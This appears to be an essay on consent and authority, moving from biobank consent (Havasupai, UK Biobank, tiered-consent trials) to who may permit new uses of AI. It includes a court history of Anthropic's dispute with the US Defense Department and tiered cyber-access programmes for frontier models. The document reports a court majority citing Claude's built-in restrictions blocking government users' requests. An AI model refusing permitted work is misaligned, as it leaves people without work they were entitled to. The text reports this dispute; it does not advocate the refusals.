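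The scope review has a drawback, which Mikkelsen and colleagues accept. A biobank that defines its scope precisely will sometimes have to turn down a study that donors would have supported if asked. If the scope is loose enough to avoid this, reviewers will have little to check a study against. Choosing better reviewers wouldn't solve this problem, because they would still decide without hearing from the donors and sometimes get borderline cases wrong.

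### When the form and the donors' expectations differ

The best-known dispute about scope involves the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona. In 1990, the tribal council authorised researchers from Arizona State University to look for a genetic link to diabetes, which was widespread in the tribe. The researchers took blood from about 100 people. They found no link and abandoned the search in 1991 without telling the tribe, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, but they collected more blood over the next few years and went on to other studies.

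In 2003 the Havasupai learned that researchers had also used their blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and they sued. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, report that the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and to return the samples. The settlement did not resolve what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later, possibly unrelated studies.

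The consent form referred to research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* concludes that this wording would have permitted the additional studies. But *Health Law*, a 2011 article in a medical ethics journal, reports that most of the people who signed had not completed high school, English was a second language for many, and all believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, however, maintains that the researchers never sought written consent from the members.

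The Havasupai did not know they were being asked for broad consent, so their case does not show that such consent is always invalid. They thought they were agreeing to one study, so they had not agreed to let the university choose later uses, however broad the wording on the form. The researchers may also have been able to foresee some of those uses. *Health Law* reports that a Professor Martin is said to have told Dr Markow, who worked on mental disorders, that he did not think the tribe would be interested in her research. She went ahead, using the tribe's samples. If that account is right, the researchers could have asked the tribe about at least one of the disputed uses.

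UK Biobank had a milder dispute about the wording of its consent form. Participants had allowed it to use their medical records. About 15 years later, it asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether this permission covered tissue, such as old biopsies, that hospital laboratories had kept as part of those records. *The research relationship* (2025) reports that about half of the respondents to UK Biobank's own survey had not realised that their records might include tissue. The regulator noted that the form did not mention tissue, and advised that consent should ensure that participants are not surprised by what researchers do. It therefore thought that UK Biobank might need to ask them for consent again.

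In 12 focus groups between November 2022 and August 2023, researchers working for UK Biobank's ethics advisory committee asked 94 participants whether they minded, a question the survey had not included. Some knew about the stored tissue and others had never thought about it, but the participants supported its use and saw no need for separate consent. They thought UK Biobank was better placed than they were to judge research. "Leave it up to them, it's their job," one said. Another expected that if UK Biobank kept asking, people would get bored and just say yes.

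These people had made much the same choice that Sheehan and colleagues describe, and they knew it. But they may not represent the other half a million participants, since the volunteers were, as the researchers acknowledge, probably among the more engaged. One volunteer trusted UK Biobank partly because they had not noticed any scandal about it. The groups met well before the online sale listings of April 2026, and some members might answer differently now.

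The two disputes suggest that a scope review should look beyond the wording of the consent form. The form the Havasupai signed allowed the studies they sued over, while UK Biobank's form didn't mention tissue, an omission that worried a regulator far more than it worried participants. Reviewers can ask whether the wording covers a study, whether the study would surprise donors, and whether donors would object to it. The answers may differ, and the last matters most to donors, but a biobank can learn it only by talking to some of them.

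Broad consent may be inadequate even when donors give it willingly. Swedish officials temporarily suspended LifeGene, a national biobank that had already recruited many people with broad consent. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) dates the suspension to 2013 and explains that the Data Inspection Board did not think the consent described the research well enough to satisfy forthcoming rules. Data protection authorities in the European Union accept broad consent for various projects within a defined scope, with additional safeguards, but not for any future research whatsoever. Wiertz and Boldt note that scholars disagree about whether the broad consent biobanks have traditionally used meets this standard.

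### How a single consent wears out

The donor's life changes as well as the research. Suppose a healthy woman of 25 gives blood and lets a biobank follow her medical records indefinitely. Her records at that point contain nothing she would mind a stranger reading. By 45, they may include treatment for depression, an abortion or injuries from a violent partner. She agreed to let researchers see her future records, but she was picturing the ones she had at 25.

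A participant in one of UK Biobank's focus groups raised a similar worry. They imagined having had a single psychotic episode, and felt less comfortable about a researcher finding it in their record 30 years later. UK Biobank reduces the problem by collecting only coded information about health conditions, not doctors' letters or notes of conversations.

Continuing information, such as a yearly newsletter, would help the woman in the example by reminding her that she was still taking part, but she would have to notice the problem and act on it herself. Critics of open-ended consent want access to new records to lapse after, say, five years unless the donor renews it. The biobank could keep using the samples and records it already had. A lapse would protect people who had forgotten about the biobank, but it would also lose the later records of people who did not mind and just failed to reply.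 Those later records may be the most valuable ones for a study of slow diseases.

Under US rules for federally supported research, a broad consent must state how long it lasts, but researchers can choose "indefinitely". In the European Union, new rules on health data limit each researcher's permit to use electronic records to ten years, with a possible extension of another ten. The limit does not give the donor another chance to decide whether the records can be used.

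### What donors will accept

Surveys in many countries have found that most people approve of broad consent, but a questionnaire may not show what they think they are approving. For *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations, in conversations averaging nearly an hour. Twelve spoke in favour of broad consent. Several saw sharing their data as a way to give something back, and people with rare diseases had particular reason to want more research.

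But much of this support was for reusing medical data in general. The interviewees criticised broad consent itself because it would give them less information, had no definite research aim and lasted too long, which are close to being its defining features. Some wanted to know which projects their data had gone to, much like the continuing information Mikkelsen and colleagues recommend. The members came from organisations that run their own patient registries, so they were probably more favourable to sharing data than most patients.

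Support also depends on who will use the data. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues cite studies in which people were less willing to share their data if pharmaceutical companies would have access. This makes the Canadian survey more troubling, since only a fifth of those patients remembered hearing that drug companies might use their samples. The findings come from different groups, so they do not show that any of the Canadian patients would have refused. But they suggest that a biobank should not treat general approval as approval of its commercial partners, and should mention those partners prominently when it asks for consent.

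Wiertz and Boldt report that willingness to give broad consent also varies with race, sex and wealth. If a group with good reason to distrust researchers stays out of a biobank, medicine based on that biobank may suit the group's members less well. Specific consent would not necessarily solve this, because long forms also put people off.

Researchers in the United States have been able to use broad consent for identifiable samples and data since 2018. But it is easier for them to remove the identifying details and use the material without asking or telling anyone, because they then do not have to keep track of who refused. The rules therefore give researchers a reason not to ask, even where donors would probably have agreed.

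### Broad consent at the hospital

Suppose the invented hospital had asked its patients for consent, and in January each had signed a form allowing software to analyse their letters "to improve care" and a committee to decide on new uses. In September, the committee would have to decide whether their consent covered looking for signs of dementia.

The consent wording would probably cover this use. Most patients would still be surprised, because they would have been thinking of summaries, and some would object because they would rather not know. The committee could hold focus groups, as UK Biobank's researchers did, to estimate how many patients objected, but these would not identify which ones. Identifying them matters more at the hospital than at a biobank, because a donor who dislikes a study suffers no direct effect from it, whereas a patient who did not want to know could learn that software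 has flagged her for possible dementia.

For the same reason, the hospital can't rely on the main argument that broad consent is informed. Mikkelsen and colleagues could set aside the details of each study because most of the risk came from the biobank's general practices. At the hospital, much of the risk comes from the particular use, since a false sign of dementia does very different harm from a clumsy summary. A patient would want to know how often the flags were wrong before agreeing, but in January nobody could have told her that there was an error rate to measure.

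Patients are also less free to refuse than biobank donors, who lose nothing by saying no. Patients depend on the hospital for treatment and may worry about seeming difficult. If they find out that software is examining the wording of their letters, some may tell their doctors less, as Ploug fears. Their care would suffer, and the letters would become less reliable for identifying dementia.

Broad consent could still cover part of the work. The Declaration of Taipei applies to uses of identifiable data beyond a patient's individual care. Comparing the model's flags with the later diagnoses of several thousand patients would be much like biobank research. The hospital could ask for broad consent to such studies, provided it explained who would approve them and on what grounds. It could also remove the names from the letters first, so that nobody was tempted to act on a flag before knowing how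 often the flags were right.

Once a doctor wants to use a flag to treat someone, the practical case for broad consent disappears, since the doctor can ask that one patient about that one decision. But the doctor has to ask before running the test, because asking afterwards "Would you like to know whether our software found signs of dementia?" gives away most of the answer.

It is too late to get prior consent from the three flagged patients who have never been assessed. The WMA says donors should know how a biobank will handle unexpected findings about them. Sheehan and colleagues think that researchers may decide not to report such findings, provided they make this clear when people consent. The hospital's notice about summarising correspondence didn't explain how unexpected findings would be handled or say that they might go unreported, so the doctors can't decide what to do by looking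 at what patients agreed to. In its statement on AI in medical care, the WMA (2025) accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, but always under human accountability. Consistent with this, each patient's own doctor could reread the letters and consider whether there was reason to suggest an assessment even without the flag.

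## Who may permit a newly possible use

Biobank donors can learn from the consent form who will choose the studies. But the hypothetical hospital's notice about summarising letters didn't name anyone who could decide whether doctors may search those letters for signs of dementia. The board, the provider, a regulator and the patients all have some claim to a say, but their claims may differ in kind. A patient who may keep her own letters out of the search has much less power than a board that decides what to offer every patient.

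### Refusing an arrangement and designing it

Sheehan and colleagues ask why participants should control how they take part in research, and call this the authority problem. Under dynamic consent or meta-consent, donors largely decide how often a biobank asks for their consent, for which studies and in how much detail. Sheehan and colleagues agree that donors may refuse to join and withdraw later. But a person can have the right to turn down an arrangement without having the right to design it, and they complain that supporters of the two models never explain why donors should have both rights.

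Organisations differ in how much they let people choose. An airline passenger chooses whether to fly, but can't send the plane somewhere else or get off once it starts to taxi. A volunteer with an overseas aid programme chooses whether to join, but the organisers decide where she goes and what she does, because the people she will help depend on volunteers keeping their commitments. Customers in a sandwich shop pick their own bread and fillings, because the shop succeeds only if they like their lunch.

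Sheehan and colleagues think a biobank is most like the aid programme. It exists to help future patients, who lose out if donors change the terms halfway through. Researchers and their overseers know what a good study needs, so they should set the terms, and donors should accept or decline them. The overseers would still consult donors, mainly to learn which terms would attract them, and might ask for fresh consent in special circumstances, such as a change in how the biobank gives access to data. UK Biobank's deal with the four drug companies looks like such a change, so even on this account its donors may have had a claim to be asked again.

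Supporters of participants' control can reasonably reply that one passenger's choice of destination would bind everyone else on the plane, whereas a donor who rules out military research binds nobody else and removes one sample from a few studies. Where donors' choices are separable, the sandwich shop is a closer comparison than the plane, and the biobank needs a reason for not offering the choice. It may have one if the software costs too much, or if so many donors of one kind would opt out that the results would become misleading, but how much these problems matter will vary from one biobank to another. Knowing how to run a good study also doesn't qualify a researcher to say which research a donor ought to support.

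The right to refuse also gives donors more influence than it seems to. A donor can offer her blood on condition that nobody uses it for military research. The biobank may turn her down, but it can't take the blood and ignore the condition. If enough donors insist on the same condition, the biobank will probably change its terms, even though none of them has authority over its research. Sheehan and colleagues therefore show that a biobank need not grant every choice donors ask for, but not that it should offer only one.

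### Risks to people who never agreed

Both sides of this argument assume that participants can say no. Offering an airline passenger fixed terms respects her because she can choose not to fly. People who live under the flight path haven't agreed to any terms, and they can't refuse the noise or the small risk of a crash.

Many of the people whom AI systems affect don't use those systems themselves. If banks had been using HAWK when Anthropic's model found its flaw, all their customers would have been at risk, including those who had never heard of the model. Customers can't opt out of a stranger's decision to let a model look for such flaws. A biobank knows who its donors are, but nobody could list all the affected customers in advance.

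Biobanks can affect outsiders too. A woman's genome reveals something about her brother, who may not have consented, and research into the origins of the Havasupai concerned members of the tribe who had given no blood. But a donor mostly permits the use of her own material, and she bears much of the risk herself. People who authorise a use of AI often put mainly others at risk. Their own willingness to accept the risk can't justify that, so their authority needs another basis.

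### People whose data trained the model

The closest counterparts to donors are the people whose words, pictures or voices developers used in training. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), both of Hugging Face, argue that these people face a "consent gap". They can agree to a company's first use of their data but can't meaningfully agree to everything a model may later produce from it.

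Pistilli and Trevelin call part of the gap the scope problem. Many people never learn that a company has taken their data. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling anyone, and used them to build a face recognition tool that police forces later used. Even people who agree can't foresee the results. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who makes recordings for a system that narrates audiobooks. The same model could make her voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with the AI voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ that let actors opt in or out and have some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone yet knows how well these agreements will protect actors.

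Companies can also work out things that people never disclosed. In a much-repeated story, a father complained to the American retailer Target because it had sent his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products. Target's program had correctly inferred her pregnancy from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. She had told the shop only what she was buying, much as the hospital's patients had supplied letters about other matters.

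The delegation reply partly answers the scope problem, which resembles the main objection to broad consent. The voice actor needs firm limits, such as "audiobooks only", and someone who will enforce them, rather than a list of every sentence the model might speak. The reply doesn't apply to people whose photographs Clearview collected, because they never delegated anything to anyone.

Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people who consent now reduce their own freedom later. For example, borrowers who let a lender train a system on their financial histories help build a system that may later be used to refuse them a loan. Withholding consent would not protect a borrower, because a lender that has trained its system on a million other customers can still score her as soon as she applies. She needs some control over how lenders use the finished system, which consent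 to training doesn't provide.

This limits how much authority people can claim over a new use on the grounds that their data went into training. The voice actor has a strong claim when a model speaks in her voice, since listeners will attribute the words to her. Someone whose cookery blog was among the billions of pages used to train the hospital's model has no particular stake in whether it flags dementia. If everyone in that position had a veto, no new use would go ahead. Some people whose data was used may instead have a claim to share in the benefits. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a medical system trained on the records of public hospitals in poor areas and then sold to private clinics for the rich.

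They would move most of the burden from individuals to developers and regulators rather than ask everyone. Defaults would protect privacy, and companies would have to show that they comply. They also mention Catherine Flick's proposal, based on work by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, to treat consent as waiving expectations people normally have of others. The hospital could therefore check whether patients have waived the expectations that a new use would breach. Patients expect staff to read their letters in order to treat them. They probably also expect that software won't search the wording for an illness nobody has mentioned, and they have done nothing to waive that expectation.

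### Developers and usage policies

At release, a developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else. It can run tests that no customer could afford, and if it hosts the model, it can block a use within hours. EU law also holds it responsible for the purpose it declares.

Developers give permission mainly through usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up. Like broad consent, a usage policy gives a general permission and lists exclusions, such as making weapons or defrauding people. According to a court record, Anthropic's policy for Claude, its family of general-purpose models, excludes "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

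A usage policy lists what it forbids and allows everything else, whereas a biobank's consent form lists what it allows and researchers need further permission for anything else. When users discover an ability that nobody had thought of, they may therefore use it straight away unless an existing exclusion happens to cover it. In this respect a usage policy is closer to blanket consent with a few exceptions.

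A biobank answers to an independent ethics committee, but a developer usually writes, interprets and amends its own policy, and it earns money from the uses it allows. The developer may also know little about the setting where its system is used. For example, a company that builds language models has no special knowledge of how an 80-year-old widower will react when told that software has detected possible signs of dementia.

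A developer has a good claim to refuse a new use, because it is supplying its own product and may know that the product isn't reliable enough, but its approval counts for less. If the developer hasn't forbidden using the system to flag dementia, the hospital can infer only that the developer didn't think of that use.

### Deployers

A hospital that deploys an AI system knows its patients and can watch what happens to them. It can tell its staff to stop using the system at short notice. It also has professional duties to its patients that a software company does not. These are good reasons to let a deployer permit many new uses, particularly those that affect only its own staff, such as drafting rotas.

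But a deployer also gains from the use. If flags save doctors' time or bring in research money, the board has a reason to judge them favourably, while mistakes harm patients. The hospital can reduce this conflict by asking each patient for permission. A bank that wants to use a model to detect fraud can't practically let each customer opt out, because fraudsters would opt out too.

When several organisations share the work, they can all fail to check whether a use is permitted. Pistilli and Trevelin describe people who let companies record them through their voice assistants to improve the service, and found out years later that contractors had been listening, sometimes to intimate conversations the devices had recorded by accident. The company, the contractor and the listener could each assume that someone else had obtained permission. Similarly, the hospital's board might rely on the provider's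 policy, while the provider relies on the hospital to follow medical law.

### The state and the affected public

A state can set rules for people who haven't agreed to them, and in a democracy those people can vote out the officials responsible. That gives it the best claim to decide on uses whose risks spread well beyond a deployer's customers. But states are often slow and may know less than the companies they regulate. They also use AI themselves, so a health ministry that wants dementia flags in every hospital is in much the same position as a hospital's board and has the same reason to be optimistic.

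The public can take part more directly. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have so little experience of using it that they can't readily judge its risks and benefits. Introducing it is a kind of experiment on society, because some of its effects appear only in use. Experiments on people normally require each person's informed consent. But no one can inform people of risks that are still unknown, and requiring everyone's consent would let one person block a technology that affects everyone.

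Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment. Several of them do some of the work of individual consent:

- The people in the experiment know about it.
- Bodies with democratic legitimacy have approved it.
- The people in it can influence how others set it up, run it and stop it.
- They can withdraw.

Other conditions would apply even if everyone had agreed. There must be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The organisers must monitor the results, contain the hazards, expand in deliberate steps and be willing to stop. They must protect vulnerable people, share risks and benefits fairly, and undo or compensate for harm.

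The hospital could meet most of these conditions. It could first test the flags on old letters with the names removed, then try them in one clinic, with a panel of patients who see the error rates and can call for a halt. The panel could not consent on behalf of other patients, but it would give them more influence than a notice in the waiting room does.

A company that releases a model to hundreds of millions of people on one day has far more difficulty meeting these conditions, because it hasn't expanded in steps and no single parliament represents all its users, let alone everyone they affect. People under the flight path can't withdraw either, so the other conditions have to do more to protect them. Democratic approval isn't enough by itself. Van de Poel adds conditions about fairness and vulnerability because a majority may approve a use whose risks fall on a minority.

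### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026, an AI developer and the U.S. government fought in court over a usage policy. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was both part of the government and a customer of the developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute.

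American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

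That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a separate reason for each of the two exclusions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

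The department's main reason was that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that the department had other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. Officials also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. An army can't sensibly rely on reaching a supplier by phone. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide on those uses if the department's intentions changed.

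Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the department (Huamani 2026, in *Judge*).

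The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026), so there are now two conflicting rulings. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. She left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing military procurement during a war.

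Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. In a four-page memo, its only analysis, the government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the department had it, or see what users asked. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the department tests each new model before using it. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

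On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulation. The majority also pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once prevented government users from getting what they asked for. Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest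 and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The designation that the Washington court upheld still keeps Claude out of the department's systems, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider government ban.

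### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether the armed forces should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it. She did not give Anthropic a right to set limits on the military, and she said the department could buy from whomever it liked. The Washington majority came closer to the question of authority when it wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. But it was reviewing a decision to exclude a supplier, so it did not need to decide who may permit a particular use of AI.

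Under the distinction between refusing and designing, Anthropic's position was much like a donor's refusal, because it declined to supply its own product for two purposes and offered to help the department replace it. Hegseth called this an attempt to seize a veto. He would have had a stronger case if no other company could do the work, because a sole supplier that refuses a use prevents it altogether. But OpenAI was ready to sign the same day, so Anthropic's refusal kept only Claude out of the excluded uses. Hegseth also threatened to do more than find another supplier. Under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic could have lost the right to refuse, and the ban on dealing with military contractors would have made refusal very expensive.

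Anthropic's reasons for the two exclusions give it different amounts of authority. It has real expertise on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, though the department runs its own tests and a later model might pass them. Whether the government should conduct mass surveillance of its citizens is a political question. Anthropic may refuse to help, but knowing how the model works gives it no better claim than anyone else to decide that question for the country.

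The department has a strong claim to democratic authority, but that claim doesn't always extend to "all lawful uses". Suppose the law lets an agency buy records of where people's phones have been. When legislators allowed this, an analyst could study perhaps a few dozen people a week. A model might combine the records of millions of people with everything they had posted online. Each step would still be lawful, although no legislator had considered the result. A permission for all lawful uses therefore covers more each time a model improves, unless legislators revise the law. This is a reason for Congress to decide, and it counts equally against leaving the decision to the department or to Anthropic.

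Congress could also make rules for every supplier, which no usage policy can do, but it would represent only some of the people at risk. Americans could vote against representatives who allowed mass surveillance, but civilians in another country, where the armed forces might use an autonomous weapon, have no vote in American elections and no contract with the company that supplied the model.

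## Tiered permission by category, user and capability

Anthropic and the Department of Defense agreed about most uses of Claude but disagreed about two. When uses are authorised separately, people can permit the ones they agree on and withhold permission for the rest. Biobanks do this by category through tiered consent. AI companies now do something similar with their strongest models, allowing some users more than others and releasing the models in stages.

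### The choices on a donor's form

The simplest tiered form offers a few levels of permission. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Related to the Inclusion of Individuals*, a review of research on health records, gives the example of a choice between the current study only, that study plus later ones on the same condition, and unlimited use. Other forms cover several categories at once. Mikkelsen and colleagues list the usual ones, including the disease, public or private research, identifiable or anonymous data, and particular institutions or researchers. Wiertz and Boldt note that donors in the European Union can also say whether their data may go to countries with different data-protection rules.

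A donor's answers can conflict. She might refuse use by companies but let anyone use her data once her name is removed. If a drug company then asks for anonymous data, her first answer forbids it and her second allows it. The biobank therefore needs a rule for which answer takes priority, and should tell her the rule when she signs.

The donor's answers also have to stay with her sample, so that a laboratory abroad that receives it eight years later can find out what she refused. Wiertz and Boldt report a proposal for standard labels that every biobank's computers could read. Without such labels, no one can guarantee that researchers will respect donors' choices.

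Some categories, such as public and private research, have no clear boundary. Much of the medical research in public institutions now involves companies, whose role ranges from occasional advice to shared patents. Mikkelsen and colleagues conclude that a biobank that lets donors choose between public and private research must either turn down every mixed project or decide on such projects without the donor. UK Biobank's sequencing project would have been a mixed project, since four drug companies helped pay for work on a publicly funded collection.

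### What people choose when they have a choice

A randomised trial in Houston compared tiered consent with two simpler forms. McGuire and colleagues (2011), in *To share or not to share*, studied 323 people who were joining one of six genome studies at Baylor College of Medicine between January 2008 and August 2009. The question was what would happen to their genetic data afterwards. Each person received one of three consent forms at random. D’Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann (2015), in *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, describe what each form offered:

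| Form | People | Choices about genetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 110 | Public release, with no alternative |
| Binary | 103 | Public release or no release |
| Tiered | 110 | Public release, release to a restricted database, or no release |

At first, 83.9% of participants chose public release. In follow-up visits, the researchers explained all three forms and let everyone choose again from all the options. Public release fell to 53.1%, while 33.1% chose the restricted database and 13.7% chose not to share. Only one person refused to join a genome study because of worries about data sharing.

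The first figure combines all three groups, including people given the traditional form, whose only choices were to agree to public release or stay out of the study. If all of them count as choosing public release, about three-quarters of the other two groups must have chosen it too. A third of participants ended up preferring the restricted database, which only one of the three forms had offered. But the follow-up visits gave people a fuller explanation as well as more options, so the options alone may not account for the change.

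More choices are of little use to people who don't understand them. Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire (2014), in *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*, report that 54% of the trial participants they surveyed either could not recall who they had agreed to share their data with or did not realise that public release meant anyone on the internet could use it. At a Texas cancer biobank, 37 people who had agreed to public release attended a session explaining it, and 14 then changed their minds. Many participants in both projects were seriously ill and trusted their doctors, so healthy volunteers might choose more cautiously from the start.

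Biobanks do not seem to need tiers to attract donors. Sanderson, Brothers and colleagues (2017), in *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, asked 13,000 American patients whether they would join an imaginary biobank. Overall, 66% were willing. The researchers had expected tiered consent to raise willingness, but it was about the same as with broad consent. The case for tiers therefore depends on whether donors prefer them.

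Most donors may never look at the tiers. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 Australians who had genetic screening before or early in pregnancy, or whose partners did. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future research, and 23.5% did so. Everyone else gave broad consent on a different page. Of those who answered the detailed questions, 78.2% would let universities use their samples and data, 59.2% would let governments and 33.7% would let companies.

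The layout of the website seems to explain much of the low response. Most participants had to open the questions from a menu, and 91% of those who made no choices never opened them. All 132 people who enrolled with a member of staff sitting beside them answered. The people who answered were similar to the rest in age, education and so on. If they were also similar in their views, thousands of people gave broad consent without noticing that they could have refused consent for companies.

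### Cancer research and cloning

Even when a donor fills in every box on a consent form with care, her samples can be used in research she objects to. In an example from Mikkelsen and colleagues, a donor allows cancer research because she thinks it valuable. She assumes that it will not involve cloning human tissue, and would refuse if she thought it might. The form doesn't ask about cloning, and she has no reason to bring it up. Years later, cloning becomes an important method for studying one type of cancer. The biobank's staff see that she agreed to cancer research and, following the rules, send her samples to a project that uses cloning.

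The form recorded the category the donor chose but not her reason. If 10,000 donors said yes to cancer research, 300 of them may have made the same assumption she did, and the biobank can't tell which ones. The staff also can't work out how broadly they may interpret the category, because that depends on what each donor cared about.

A refusal can also go wrong in this way. Someone may refuse all companies because she doesn't want an insurer to see her data, which also keeps it from a small firm working on her daughter's illness. She might have agreed to share it with the firm if the form had asked about insurers separately.

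Mikkelsen and colleagues use the example against tiered consent, but ordinary broad consent would do no better. A donor who had agreed to "health-related research" would have ended up in the same project, with no chance to refuse anything else. Tiers do, however, make staff more likely to assume wrongly that a donor who has made detailed choices has already said everything she would object to. A biobank could reduce this risk by reviewing new methods separately, as Mikkelsen and colleagues recommend for deep broad consent, even when the disease category is not new.

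The biobank could also ask donors what they would object to in any kind of research. "Do not clone my tissue" applies to research on cancer, diabetes and diseases nobody has described yet. But donors can rule out cloning only if they, or whoever wrote the form, thought of it. For methods nobody has thought of, the biobank would have to go back to donors, either by asking everyone or by letting each donor say in advance when to ask, as in meta-consent.

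### AI access by type of user

Anthropic at first gave access to its Mythos models by invitation, through Project Glasswing, which it later expanded by about 150 organisations. In June 2026 it released a version called Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations. After export controls had made Mythos 5 unavailable, the US government allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, but Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that it was unclear which ones.

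Organisations can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Scientists use a Life Sciences Verification Program, and security workers use a separate scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Studying malware, responding to attacks, confirming weaknesses | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
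| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a passport or other official photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also gives its registration number and confirms that it has certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, it must carry out background checks on its staff and show that they are real testers, for example through professional certificates or a past test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs a second approval to work for clients. Extortion, election interference and attacks that cause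 physical damage are forbidden even at the highest level.

Anthropic reports little about how well this works. It acknowledges that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked, and that high demand has slowed decisions on Red Team Access. In its description of the programme, it doesn't say how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users it later catches misusing a model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the checks keep out attackers or mainly people with poor paperwork.

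OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the two companies' approaches as similar. So does *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post by Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's scheme and applied for Anthropic's.

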